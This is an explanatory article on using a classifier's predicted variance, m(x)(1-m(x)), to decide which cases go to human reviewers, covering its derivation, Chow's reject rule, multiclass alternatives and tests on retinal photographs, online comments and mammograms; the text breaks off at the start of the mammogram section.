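# Predicted variance as a signal for deferring a classifier's cases to humans

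## What is deferral, and what does m(x)(1 - m(x)) measure?

Deferral means sending a case to a human instead of acting on the output of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, a classifier can check photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness in which high blood sugar damages the vessels of the retina. A clinic can act on the classifier's output when the photograph is clear and send doubtful ones to a doctor. Deferral also suits content moderation and fraud detection.

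To defer sensibly, the clinic needs a way to tell doubtful photographs from clear ones. One candidate measure can be calculated with simple arithmetic from a number the classifier already produces.

That number is m(x), the probability that the classifier gives to the positive label for input x. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on doctors' grades of photographs. The grades run from 1 (no disease) to 5 (the most advanced form), and a grade of 3 or above means that the patient needs a specialist immediately. For each photograph, the network gives the five grades probabilities that add up to 1. The sum for grades 3, 4 and 5 is m(x), here the probability of "refer". A photograph with 0.30 on grade 3, 0.15 on grade 4 and 0.05 on grade 5 has m(x) = 0.5.

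To turn the probability m(x) into a decision, the clinic picks a decision threshold, and the classifier's answer is "positive" whenever m(x) is at or above it. The clinic can choose a value other than the obvious 0.5. Raghu and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier referred as many patients as the doctors' grades did, which keeps the resources needed to act on referrals at a level the clinic can already provide.

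The clinic also has to fix its review budget, the share of cases that humans can handle. In *PairAudit*, on detecting network intrusions, Tao and Jiang (2026) let reviewers see 10% of cases. Raghu and colleagues instead define the budget as a total number of doctor readings, and one photograph can receive several. With 1,000 photographs and 1,000 readings, automating half the photographs leaves two readings for each of the rest.

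Deferral does not have to depend on uncertainty. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a workflow in which an ophthalmologist reviewed only the images that the AI marked positive. For diabetic retinopathy, doctors saw only 7.3–8.0% of images, but sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes that the process catches) fell from 0.917 to 0.884. Under such a rule, a doctor reviews an image with m(x) = 0.999 but not one just below the threshold. Deferral by uncertainty instead sends people the cases with m(x) near 0.5 and automates those with m(x) near 0 or 1.

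### The variance of a yes-or-no outcome

Let the true label Y be 1 if the patient needs a referral and 0 if not. Suppose Y is 1 with probability m(x), which we shorten to m. The mean of Y is then 1·m + 0·(1 - m) = m.

The variance is the average squared distance from that mean. With probability m the label is 1, at a squared distance of (1 - m)². With probability 1 - m the label is 0, at a squared distance of m². So

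Var(Y) = m(1 - m)² + (1 - m)m² = m(1 - m)[(1 - m) + m] = m(1 - m).

The variance score, m(x)(1 - m(x)), can also be written as 1/4 - (m(x) - 1/2)². It depends only on how far m(x) is from 0.5, so values of 0.2 and 0.8 get the same score. The score peaks at 0.25 when m(x) = 0.5 and falls to zero when m(x) is 0 or 1.

The table lists the predicted variance, m(x)(1 - m(x)), next to the predicted error, which is the probability implied by m(x) that the classifier's answer is wrong. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the predicted error is the smaller of m(x) and 1 - m(x).

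| m(x) | Variance score | Share of the maximum | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 96% | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 64% | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 36% | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 4.0% | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.4% | 0.001 |

The variance curve is flat near its peak at 0.5, so going from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the predicted error by a fifth but the variance score by only 4%. As m(x) approaches 1, the two columns become nearly equal, and both fall about tenfold between 0.99 and 0.999. Over 10,000 photographs, that drop means 10 expected mistakes instead of 100, provided that the probabilities are right.

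The score m(x)(1 - m(x)) is the variance of the label Y, assuming m(x) is the true probability. It does not measure uncertainty in m(x) itself, such as how much m(x) would change if someone retrained the network on different photographs.

### Ranking and size

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 photographs and enough doctors to review 100 of them. Staff sort the photographs by variance score and send the top 100 to the doctors. Because the number of deferred cases is fixed, only the ranking matters, so staff would choose the same 100 photographs if they multiplied every score by four, took its square root, or sorted by closeness to 0.5 instead.

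Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, call a score s "proper" if r(x) < r(x′) always implies s(x) < s(x′), where r(x) is the expected loss from acting on the classifier's answer for x. They show that a proper score is enough to build the best rule for a fixed share of accepted cases. The variance score is proper if m(x) is the true probability, the decision threshold is 0.5 and both kinds of mistake have the same loss, but it may not be if any of these conditions fails.

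Patients arrive over time, so in practice the ranking usually becomes a cutoff. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a clinical protocol that uses one. Staff fix the automatically accepted share at 50%, rank 120–300 local cases by a score of how well the evidence supports each answer, and lock the resulting cutoff. The protocol then tests whether the accepted cases meet a clinical target. If they fail, it applies a stricter check that compares five runs of the system, and if that fails too, clinicians review everything. The choice of cutoff doesn't depend on the score's units. But a locked cutoff guarantees the 50% share only for cases like those used to set it, so a new mix of patients can change how many cases clinicians have to review.

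A cutoff on the variance score is equivalent to a pair of thresholds on m(x). For example, the score is above 0.16 when m(x) is between 0.2 and 0.8. Muric and Minton (2026) study this kind of band in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. Their system rejects cases below the lower threshold, accepts cases above the upper one and sends the rest to a person. The review budget limits how wide the band can be.

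If the clinic pays for each review instead of having a fixed quota, it can't compare the variance score directly with the price. Suppose a mistake costs 1, a review costs 0.18 and the reviewer is always right. A photograph with m(x) = 0.8 has a predicted error of 0.2, which is more than 0.18, so the review is worth buying. But its variance score is 0.16, and comparing that with 0.18 would wrongly keep the case automated. Converting the price in the same way, to 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476, gives the right decision, because 0.16 is more than 0.1476. The conversion works only if the values of m(x) are accurate, not just their order.

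When one kind of error costs much more than another, the exact size of a small error probability matters a great deal. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, use a classifier that flags days when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert's review at 1. If the expert is always right, review is worthwhile on a day marked safe when the chance of error is above 1 in 100, and on a day marked warm when it is above 1 in 3. A day marked safe should therefore go to the expert if its chance of error is 0.02, but not if it is 0.005. A score that ranks the days perfectly but doubles every small value will send too many of them to the expert.

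The usual measure of ranking quality is AUC, the chance that a score places a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. When the goal is to find mistakes, the positives are the classifier's errors. If two errors have variance scores of 0.24 and 0.09, and three correct answers have scores of 0.16, 0.0099 and 0.000999, there are six pairs of an error and a correct answer. The error scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.09 against 0.16), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

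AUC measures only how well a score ranks cases, so it can be misleading when each review costs money. On the river data, the classifier's own confidence ranked its errors with an AUC of 0.869. The variance score would have the same AUC because it ranks cases in the same order. A separate model that Yu and colleagues trained to estimate the risk of error reached 0.889. But at the prices above, a simple rule based on confidence cost 0.416 per day, with reviews on 31.0% of days, while the trained model cost 0.567, with reviews on 44.0%. The trained model had to be accurate around an error probability of 0.01, and it had only 1,195 training examples, about 8% of them errors.

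### What the probability may hide

The derivation of the variance assumed that the label is positive with probability m(x). A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the model is calibrated, about 80 of 100 photographs with m(x) = 0.8 should need a referral. If only 60 do, the label's variance in that group is 0.24, and the variance score of 0.16 understates it by a third.

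Raghu and colleagues note that deep neural networks tend to be poorly calibrated. This does not affect the referral decisions in their paper, which depend only on the order of the m(x) values. But miscalibration can change the ranking of the variance scores as well as their size, because the score peaks at m(x) = 0.5 wherever the true probabilities lie. Suppose two photographs have true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, and the network outputs 0.5 and 0.8. The outputs are in the right order, but the true variances are 0.21 and 0.24 while the scores are 0.25 and 0.16, so the wrong photograph is deferred first.

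How much risk this adds depends on how far off the probabilities are. *ConfTriage* (2026) describes a triage scheme for lung nodules that defers by a threshold on a language model's stated probability, and includes a theorem comparing the scheme with an ideal deferral rule that has the same specialist behind it. According to the theorem, the extra risk comes from the average gap between stated and true probabilities and from the cases where the two rules disagree about whether to defer.

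Even a sensible 0.5 can arise for different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both. The coin flip involves data uncertainty (also called aleatoric), which remains however much the model learns, because the input does not determine the label. The word involves model uncertainty (or epistemic), which comes from limited training data and which more data could reduce, just as a dictionary would settle what the word means. In eye screening, a photograph on the border between grades 2 and 3 that experienced doctors disagree about would be a case of data uncertainty. A photograph from a type of camera that is rare in the training set would add model uncertainty.

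The distinction between the two can depend on which features the classifier has. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the classifier has one feature and separate cleanly when it has a second. This matters for deferral because a doctor who also has the patient's history or another scan may be able to settle a case that is ambiguous from the photograph alone, while a doctor with only the photograph may do no better than the classifier.

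A single probability cannot show which situation the clinic is in. In another of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's examples, one coin is known to be fair and another has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. For both coins, the probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2 and the variance score is 0.25.

### A function of m(x) alone

The coins illustrate the score's central limitation, which is that it depends only on m(x) and so contains no information that m(x) lacks. (It contains slightly less, because m(x) = 0.1 and m(x) = 0.9 produce the same score.) Two photographs with m(x) = 0.97 both score 0.0291, even if one resembles thousands of training images and the other resembles none. If the network is wrong about the unfamiliar one, the low score still puts it near the back of the queue. Tao and Jiang describe the consequence for intrusion detection, where a detector may confidently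 classify a new kind of attack as harmless traffic, and reviewers who start with the least confident predictions run out of budget before they reach the attack.

The classifier's output m(x) also contains no information about the doctor. Deferral reduces mistakes only on cases where the human does better than the machine, so Raghu and colleagues treat triage as a case-by-case comparison of the algorithm's error with the human's. They call m(x)(1 - m(x)) "the simplest heuristic" for the algorithm's error. They found no comparably natural formula for the human's error, so they trained separate networks to predict both. In their eye-screening tests, the variance score alone beat both full automation and doctors working alone, and the trained predictors gained more.

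## Why is this score the natural default?

If m(x) is the true probability of a positive label, the variance score equals the average squared error of the best possible forecast. It also equals half the chance that two independent labels for the same case disagree.

To see where squared error comes in, suppose a photograph has a true probability m of needing a referral and the network outputs q. The forecast misses by 1 - q if the patient needs a referral and by q if not, so the average squared error is

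m(1 - q)² + (1 - m)q² = m(1 - m) + (q - m)².

The last term vanishes when q = m, which leaves m(1 - m). If m is 0.6 and the network outputs 0.8, the error is 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, split the expected loss of a forecast in this way for a family of loss functions. They attribute the part that remains even when the forecast is perfect to data uncertainty, and the excess to the learner's imperfect knowledge. The variance score estimates only the data uncertainty.

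The variance score, m(1 - m), is half the probability that two labels for the same photograph disagree. If each label is independently positive with probability m, the two differ with probability m(1 - m) + (1 - m)m = 2m(1 - m). At m = 0.9, the labels differ 18% of the time and the variance score is 0.09.

### Several formulas, one ranking

With two classes, a deferral system ranks cases in the same order whether it uses predicted variance or another common uncertainty score.

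Write e for the predicted error. With a decision threshold of 0.5, e is either m or 1 - m, and both give the same product, so the variance score is e(1 - e). The distance of m from 0.5 is 1/2 - e. Entropy, the average number of bits it takes to record the label, is -e log₂ e - (1 - e) log₂(1 - e). Two lines prove that these scores all sort cases exactly as e does:

If e < e′ ≤ 1/2, then e′(1 - e′) - e(1 - e) = (e′ - e)(1 - e - e′) > 0, because e + e′ < 1.

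As e rises towards 1/2, the distance 1/2 - e falls, and entropy rises because its slope, log₂((1 - e)/e), is positive.

Here is a check on four photographs.

| m(x) | Predicted error e | Variance score e(1 - e) | Entropy (bits) | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.993 | 0.05 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.934 | 0.15 |
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.1056 | 0.529 | 0.38 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.0291 | 0.194 | 0.47 |

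Every column puts the photographs in the same order, from most to least doubtful.

Hofman and colleagues note this equivalence. In their framework, each formula is the lowest average loss that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can achieve, and the formulas differ because the losses differ. Counting mistakes gives e. Squared error gives the variance score, or twice that score if one adds up the squared errors for both classes, as they do. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, gives entropy.

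*Know When to Abstain* (2025) analyses another popular score, the gap between a classifier's two largest logits (the raw outputs that a network converts into probabilities). With two classes, the gap equals the natural logarithm of (1 - e)/e, so it also produces the same ranking.

This algebra holds even if m(x) is wrong. If a network's probabilities are badly wrong, all of these scores produce the same bad ranking, and replacing variance with entropy won't fix it. If a benchmark reports that one score ranks two-class cases better than another, the difference must come from something other than the choice of score, such as rounding.

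### Chow's rule

Staff can use a ranking to decide which photographs to send first, but not where to stop. Chow's rule is the classic way to set that cutoff. Chow (1957) treated machine character recognition as a statistical decision, with weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) studied how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more. In the simplest version of the rule, a correct answer has a loss of 0, a mistake has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. The machine should reject a case when its predicted error exceeds c.

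No other rule does better. Acting on the classifier's answer for a photograph gives an average loss of e, and rejecting the photograph gives a loss of c. The total loss is the sum over all photographs, and the choice made for one doesn't affect the loss on another, so the total is lowest when each photograph gets the option with the smaller loss.

When rejected cases go to a doctor, c has to include the doctor's mistakes as well as the doctor's time. If a reading costs 0.06 and the doctor is wrong on 4% of photographs, c is 0.1.

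Because e(1 - e) rises with e up to 1/2, e > c is equivalent to e(1 - e) > c(1 - c) when c is at most 1/2. If c is above 1/2, deferral is never worthwhile, since e can't exceed 1/2, and the converted cutoff is misleading. For c = 0.6, that cutoff is 0.24, and staff who used it would defer photographs that they should automate.

With c = 0.1, the variance cutoff is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and staff defer photographs with m(x) between 0.1 and 0.9. Of the four in the table, they defer three and automate the one at 0.97, for an expected loss of 3 × 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.33. The expected loss would be 0.95 if they automated all four and 0.4 if they deferred all four. As in the earlier example with c = 0.18, comparing the variance directly with c would automate some photographs that should go to a doctor.

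Comparing the variance directly with the rejection penalty is correct when the prediction is a number and the loss is its squared error. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, state Chow's framework in general form: reject when the expected loss of the best prediction exceeds the rejection penalty. Under squared error, that expected loss is the variance. Suppose a photograph has m(x) = 0.89 and the penalty is 0.1. A clinic penalized for wrong referral decisions should defer it because the predicted error is 0.11, while a forecaster whose probabilities are scored by squared error should keep it because the variance is 0.0979.

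Many clinics have a quota of reviews but no explicit price for them. Chow's 1970 paper connects the two through a result that *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates. On a plot of the error rate against the share of rejected cases, the steepness of the curve at any point equals the rejection threshold at that point. This is because lowering the threshold slightly from t sends cases with a predicted error of about t for review, so each extra review removes about t mistakes.

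For example, suppose the values of m(x) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that predicted errors are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. If every photograph with a predicted error above t goes to doctors, they review a share 1 - 2t of the photographs, and the classifier makes mistakes on a share t² of all photographs. With no reviews, t is 0.5 and the classifier is wrong on 25% of photographs. Reviewing 20% of them lowers t to 0.4 and the mistakes to 16%. Raising the review budget from 80% to 100% adds the same number of reviews but only reduces the mistakes from 1% to zero. A clinic with unlimited doctors would also choose t = 0.4 if it considered each review as bad as 0.4 of a mistake.

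Chow also noted that the error rate follows from the reject function, which gives the share of rejected cases at each threshold. A clinic can measure that share on unlabelled photographs, and so estimate the error rate without paying for doctors' expensive labels. The estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it.

### What the rule assumes

The case for deferring everything with a variance score above c(1 - c) rests on four assumptions:

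- The probabilities are true.
- A false alarm costs the same as a missed case. With unequal costs, the cases most worth reviewing need not be the ones near 0.5.
- The decision threshold is 0.5. If a clinic lowers it to 0.3, a photograph with m(x) = 0.4 gets the answer "refer", which is wrong with probability 0.6. At m(x) = 0.6 the same answer is wrong with probability 0.4. Both photographs have a variance score of 0.24.
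- The human costs the same, and is equally accurate, on every case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the rejection cost as c(x), which can differ between cases, and a single cutoff is then no longer enough.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only when the true probabilities are known exactly, which they never are in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

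Chow's rule can tolerate a good deal of error in the probabilities, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c = 0.2, it is enough to know that the probability is above 0.8. Whether it is above 0.88 or above 0.96 doesn't affect the decision. A network could be wrong about nearly every value and still make every decision correctly, as long as each value fell on the right side of 0.2 and 0.8.

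With a fixed review budget, the order in which a score ranks cases determines which ones go to humans. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define the ideal order as ranking cases by the true chance that the classifier's answer is correct. They measure ranking error as the accuracy a system loses by automating the wrong cases. Suppose four photographs have true chances of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the clinic can automate two. The best pair has an average accuracy of 0.925. If the score selects the photographs at 0.95 and 0.8 instead, the average falls to 0.875, so the ranking error is 0.05. The variance score has no ranking error if its assumptions hold.

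### More than two classes

The variance score extends naturally to more than two classes. For each class k, the answer to the yes-or-no question "is it class k?" has variance p(1 - p), where p is the probability of that class. Summing these variances over all classes gives 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, also known as Gini impurity. With two classes the total is 2m(1 - m), so the ranking is the same as before.

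With four classes, the formulas can disagree.

| Class probabilities | 1 minus top probability | 1 minus sum of squares | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 1.71 |

Ranking by top probability sends the case split evenly between two classes to a human first. The sum of squares and entropy both put the other case first, because the probability outside its top class is spread over three classes.

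If the goal is to avoid mistakes and the probabilities are true, top probability is the right score. Sending the evenly split case to a perfect reviewer leaves 0.45 expected mistakes, while sending the other case leaves 0.5. The 0.63 is the chance of a mistake for someone who picks a label at random according to the probabilities, whereas the classifier always picks the most likely label.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove the general version. They take the average loss on the cases the classifier keeps, then average that over every possible share of rejected cases. The result is lowest when the classifier rejects the cases with the highest expected loss first, because the cases it keeps longest count in the most averages. With expected losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, this order gives about 0.16 and the reverse gives about 0.31. So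 the uncertainty score should match the loss: 1 minus the top probability for counting mistakes, 1 minus the sum of squared probabilities for squared error, and entropy for log loss.

They tested this with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) on a forest-cover dataset. For each of the three losses, the matching score gave the best ranking, most clearly when the loss counted mistakes. They expect the differences to be small on image benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, where the classifier usually gives substantial probability to only a few classes.

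*Know When to Abstain* reaches the same conclusion about top probability using hypothesis testing. If the top probability equals the chance that the answer is correct, no other score catches more mistakes while rejecting the same number of correct answers. This condition does not restrict how the classifier divides the remaining probability among the other classes.

### DOCTOR and the case for the sum of squares

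In *DOCTOR*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) make the best-known argument for the sum of squares. They object that using only the top probability discards potentially useful information in the rest of the output. Writing g for the sum of squares, they prove that the true chance of error lies between 1 - √g and 1 - g, give or take a margin that grows with the gap between the true and predicted distributions. For the scattered case above, the limits without the margin are 0.39 and 0.63. These bounds make the sum a reasonable stand-in for the chance of error, but they give no reason to prefer it to the top probability, because when the margin is zero, the chance of error is exactly 1 minus the top probability.

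Their experiments compare three scores that use only the classifier's output probabilities: the sum of squares, the odds of error calculated from the top probability, and the top probability itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each score rejects when it catches 95% of the mistakes, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Sum of squares | Odds of error | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
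| CIFAR-10 (images) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 40.6 | 40.6 | 40.5 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 45.8 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| SVHN (images) | 38.6 | 39.7 | 38.6 |
| Amazon Fashion (text) | 27.1 | 26.3 | 50.1 |
| Amazon Software (text) | 73.2 | 73.2 | 86.6 |
| IMDb (text) | 54.2 | 54.4 | 61.7 |

On the text datasets, the sum of squares seems to do much better than the other two scores, but the gaps must come from how the experiment turned scores into error rates, not from a better ranking. The odds of error are the top probability on another scale, so the last two columns should be identical on every dataset, yet on Amazon Fashion they are 26.3 and 50.1. IMDb reviews have only two labels, so all three columns should agree there. The choice of thresholds is one possible cause, and the paper has an appendix on how their range affects the results. On the image datasets, the sum of squares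 and top probability are never more than 0.3 points apart.

Granese and colleagues got a larger gain on CIFAR-10, from 17.9% to 13.9%, by slightly altering each image before scoring it. That gain doesn't come from the formula alone, because the alteration requires the network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in the image.

Later work also shows no clear advantage for the sum of squares. Software testers use the same formula, under the name DeepGini, to find inputs that a network is likely to get wrong. *MetaSel* (2025) cites an extensive earlier study in which DeepGini did not consistently beat 1 minus the top probability. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026), on systems that answer questions about video and sound, still treats DOCTOR's score as a robust baseline that takes little compute. It adds that DOCTOR and top probability are both limited by using only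 the network's final outputs, without signals from inside it.

A clinic with a yes-or-no decision can avoid the issue by adding up the probabilities of the classes that lead to the same decision before it calculates a score. Suppose the eye-screening network gives grades 4 and 5 a probability of 0.5 each. The sum-of-squares score over the five grades is 0.5, which suggests a doubtful case. But both grades mean "refer", so m(x), the total probability of "refer", is 1 and the variance score is zero.

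## How well has it worked when tested?

Three studies have tested deferral by the variance score, or by a score that ranks cases in the same order. On photographs of the retina, deferral led to fewer mistakes than either the classifier or doctors made alone. Moderators of online comments who have little time would catch more mistakes with this method than by starting with the comments that look most toxic. On mammograms, a hybrid system came close to the results of two radiologists while sending them 38% fewer exams.

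None of the studies gave deferred cases to people doing live work. Two used decisions doctors had already made, and one simulated a moderator who never makes a mistake.

### Eye photographs

Raghu and colleagues used photographs that many doctors had graded independently. Several doctors had also discussed each photograph and agreed on a final grade, which the researchers treated as correct. Having so many grades let them simulate different ways of allocating doctors' time without recruiting more doctors.

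They ranked the photographs by a triage score and automated the safest ones. They then divided a fixed number of doctor readings equally among the rest. For each of these photographs, they drew its share of readings at random from the recorded grades and took a majority vote. They repeated this with 0% to 100% of the photographs automated.

Doctors alone were wrong on about 5.5% of photographs, the classifier alone on about 4%, and the best mix of the two on about 3.5%. The paper reports the 3.5% as the result of "optimal triage", not of the variance score, and it compares three triage scores.

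| Triage score | What it needs | Reduction in mistakes | Share automated before the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance score | m(x) only | Smallest | 35% |
| Predicted doctor error minus predicted classifier error | Two extra trained networks | Larger | 44% |
| True doctor error minus true classifier error | The correct answers | Largest | Not reported |

The paper shows the variance score's error rate only as a plotted curve, which dips below the error rates for full automation and for doctors alone. The third score is a benchmark that no clinic could use, because it requires knowing the answers in advance. It performs much better than the other two, which suggests that triage could improve a lot.

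Some of the improvement comes from second opinions, because automating some photographs gives doctors time to read the others more than once. A clinic that used the saved time for something else would gain less, because a single doctor was more reliable than the classifier on only about 5% of photographs.

The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which the researchers went through each ranking, starting with the safest photographs, until the classifier made its first mistake. They averaged the results over three training runs of the network. If the classifier makes 40 mistakes on 1,000 photographs and none on the safest 350, all 40 are among the other 650, where its error rate is about 6.2%. An error-free group is valuable to a clinic that considers a machine's mistake much worse than a doctor's, because even a tenfold penalty for each machine mistake adds nothing when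 the classifier makes none.

A clinic shouldn't expect zero errors on new patients, though. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 500 photographs chosen in advance, its true error rate on such photographs could still be as high as 0.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The researchers set the edge of the group by looking at where the first mistake fell, which makes the result even more optimistic. The 3.5% has the same problem, because they searched for the best automated share on the photographs they used to measure it, whereas a clinic has to choose the share before it knows the answers.

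Raghu and colleagues repeated the tests on a second set of photographs that had no agreed grades. They used half of each photograph's grades to define the truth and the other half to stand in for the doctors. These labels were noisier, and the overall error rate was about 10%. Triage with the trained networks still beat both full automation and doctors alone.

However, the networks were no longer better at finding an error-free group. In one of the three trainings, they ranked two misclassified photographs among the safest 10%, which cut the error-free share from 24% to 10%. Apart from those two mistakes, the networks and the variance score did about equally well. The gap between 35% and 44% is therefore weak evidence that the extra networks are better at this task.

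### Review efficiency

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, tested the variance score on comment moderation. They trained classifiers to estimate m(x), the probability that a comment is toxic, and sent a fixed share of comments to a simulated moderator.

To measure how well a queue uses the moderator's time, they defined review efficiency as the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. It is connected to the accuracy of the whole system by a simple identity:

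joint accuracy = model accuracy + review share × review efficiency.

The system gets a comment right when the model classifies it correctly or when the moderator corrects the model's mistake. The share of comments the model classifies correctly is its accuracy, and the share the moderator corrects is the share reviewed multiplied by the model's error rate on those comments.

On Wikipedia comments, the plain version of the model had an accuracy of 92.3%, or about 77 mistakes per 1,000 comments. Suppose the moderator reviews 100 of the 1,000:

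- Choosing comments at random finds about 8 mistakes, for a review efficiency of 0.077 and a joint accuracy of 93.1%.
- A queue with a review efficiency of 0.4 finds 40 mistakes and raises joint accuracy to 96.3%.
- A perfect queue finds all 77. Its review efficiency is 0.77, the highest possible at this review share, and joint accuracy is 100%.

For a given model and review share, a queue with higher review efficiency always gives higher joint accuracy. But comparing models requires both their accuracy without review and their review efficiency, because a better model leaves fewer mistakes to find. Kivlichan and colleagues also trained models with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples, and this raised the plain model's accuracy to 94.8%. At a review share of 10%, that model would need a review efficiency of only about 0.16 to reach the same 96.3% joint accuracy.

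The identity assumes that the moderator is always right. If moderators get 10 of the 100 reviewed comments wrong, the queue with an efficiency of 0.4 improves the total by 30 comments instead of 40. In general, the gain is the review share multiplied by the difference between review efficiency and the moderators' error rate, so review makes the results worse when the moderators' error rate exceeds review efficiency.

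### Online comments

Kivlichan and colleagues trained models based on BERT, a widely used language model, on comments posted on Wikipedia discussion pages from 2004 to 2015. They tested the models on other comments from the same source and on about a million reader comments posted on roughly 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. About 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments and 2.5% of the news comments are toxic. The researchers compared five ways of calculating m(x), some of which average several predictions, and varied the share of comments sent to human review from 0.1% to 20%.

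They compared two queues. The first, which is common in practice, starts with the comments that have the highest m(x). The second ranks comments by variance score.

In the reported results, the variance queue raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. It also raised the joint AUC, which measures how well the system separates toxic comments from harmless ones after the moderator's corrections, by about 0.01. That increase is small, but the plain model's AUC on Wikipedia comments was already 0.973. On those comments, switching queues improved the joint AUC more than any change to the model did, at every share of comments reviewed.

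The gain in review efficiency holds only when moderators review a small share of comments. When they can review more, the toxicity queue catches more mistakes. For models trained in the ordinary way, the paper's plots of accuracy and of the share of mistakes caught show this crossover when moderators review roughly 10–15% of Wikipedia comments or 2–5% of news comments.

The crossover occurs because these models produce more false alarms than missed toxic comments. Suppose a model flags 160 of 1,000 comments, 70 of them wrongly, and misses 10 toxic ones. A moderator who works down from the highest m(x) finds few mistakes at first, because the model is usually right when m(x) is close to 1. But after 160 reviews, the moderator has seen every flagged comment and caught all 70 false alarms. A moderator who starts with the comments whose m(x) is closest to 0.5 finds mistakes sooner, but spends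 some of the 160 reviews on comments below 0.5, where this model rarely errs, and doesn't reach the false alarms with the highest m(x).

The same reasoning explains the earlier crossover on news comments. Toxic comments are rarer there, so a moderator can get through the flagged comments in fewer reviews.

The variance queue kept the higher joint AUC even past the crossover. Joint accuracy counts mistakes at one decision threshold, while AUC measures how well the system separates toxic from harmless comments across all thresholds. A platform that has already chosen its threshold and has many moderators may care more about joint accuracy.

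The toxicity queue can also suit platforms that remove a comment only after a moderator approves the removal, because someone has to look at the most toxic comments even when the model is almost certainly right. For such platforms, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest testing a queue that mixes highly toxic comments with highly uncertain ones.

### The move to news comments

News comments were a harder test because they covered different topics and contained more unusual language. The table shows the plain model's results on both sources.

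| Measure | Wikipedia comments | News comments |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for toxicity | 0.973 | 0.780 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 96.3% |
| Precision-recall area for finding errors | 0.405 | 0.358 |
| AUC for finding errors | 0.923 | 0.941 |

The model's accuracy rose even though it became much worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. This can happen because toxic comments are rare on the news sites. A program that called every comment harmless would be right about 97.5% of the time, more often than the model.

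The third row shows the measure that Kivlichan and colleagues prefer for ranking errors. It is the area under a curve that plots review efficiency against the share of the model's mistakes found so far as a moderator works through the queue. A perfect queue has an area of 1. On news comments, the area fell from 0.405 to 0.358, which the paper describes as a noticeable drop in the quality of the uncertainty scores.

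That drop is hard to interpret because the area depends on how common mistakes are. Ordering cases at random gives an area about equal to the model's error rate, which was 0.077 on Wikipedia comments and 0.037 on news comments. With about half as many mistakes, even an equally good ranking would tend to get a lower area. The AUC for finding errors doesn't depend on how common they are, and it rose slightly. So for the plain model, reviewers would find fewer mistakes per review on news comments, but the results don't establish that the variance score was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

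Focal loss improved the model's predictions but not its ranking of errors. On news comments, it raised the plain model's AUC for toxicity from 0.780 to 0.801 but lowered the precision-recall area for ranking errors from 0.358 to 0.302. The focal-loss models still tended to have the higher joint AUC because their better predictions outweighed the less efficient use of human review.

The largest gap in the evidence is how well human moderators would judge the comments sent to them. Real moderators disagree about what is toxic, and they may disagree most about comments scored near 0.5. The 30-point gain in review efficiency measures how many of the model's mistakes reach a person, who may not correct them all.

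### Mammograms

Sarah Verboom's team at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands ran the largest medical test. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, the team used 41,469 screening exams of 15,522 women from the Dutch national programme, taken in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. Radiologists had found 332 cancers at screening, and another 34, called interval cancers, appeared between screenings.

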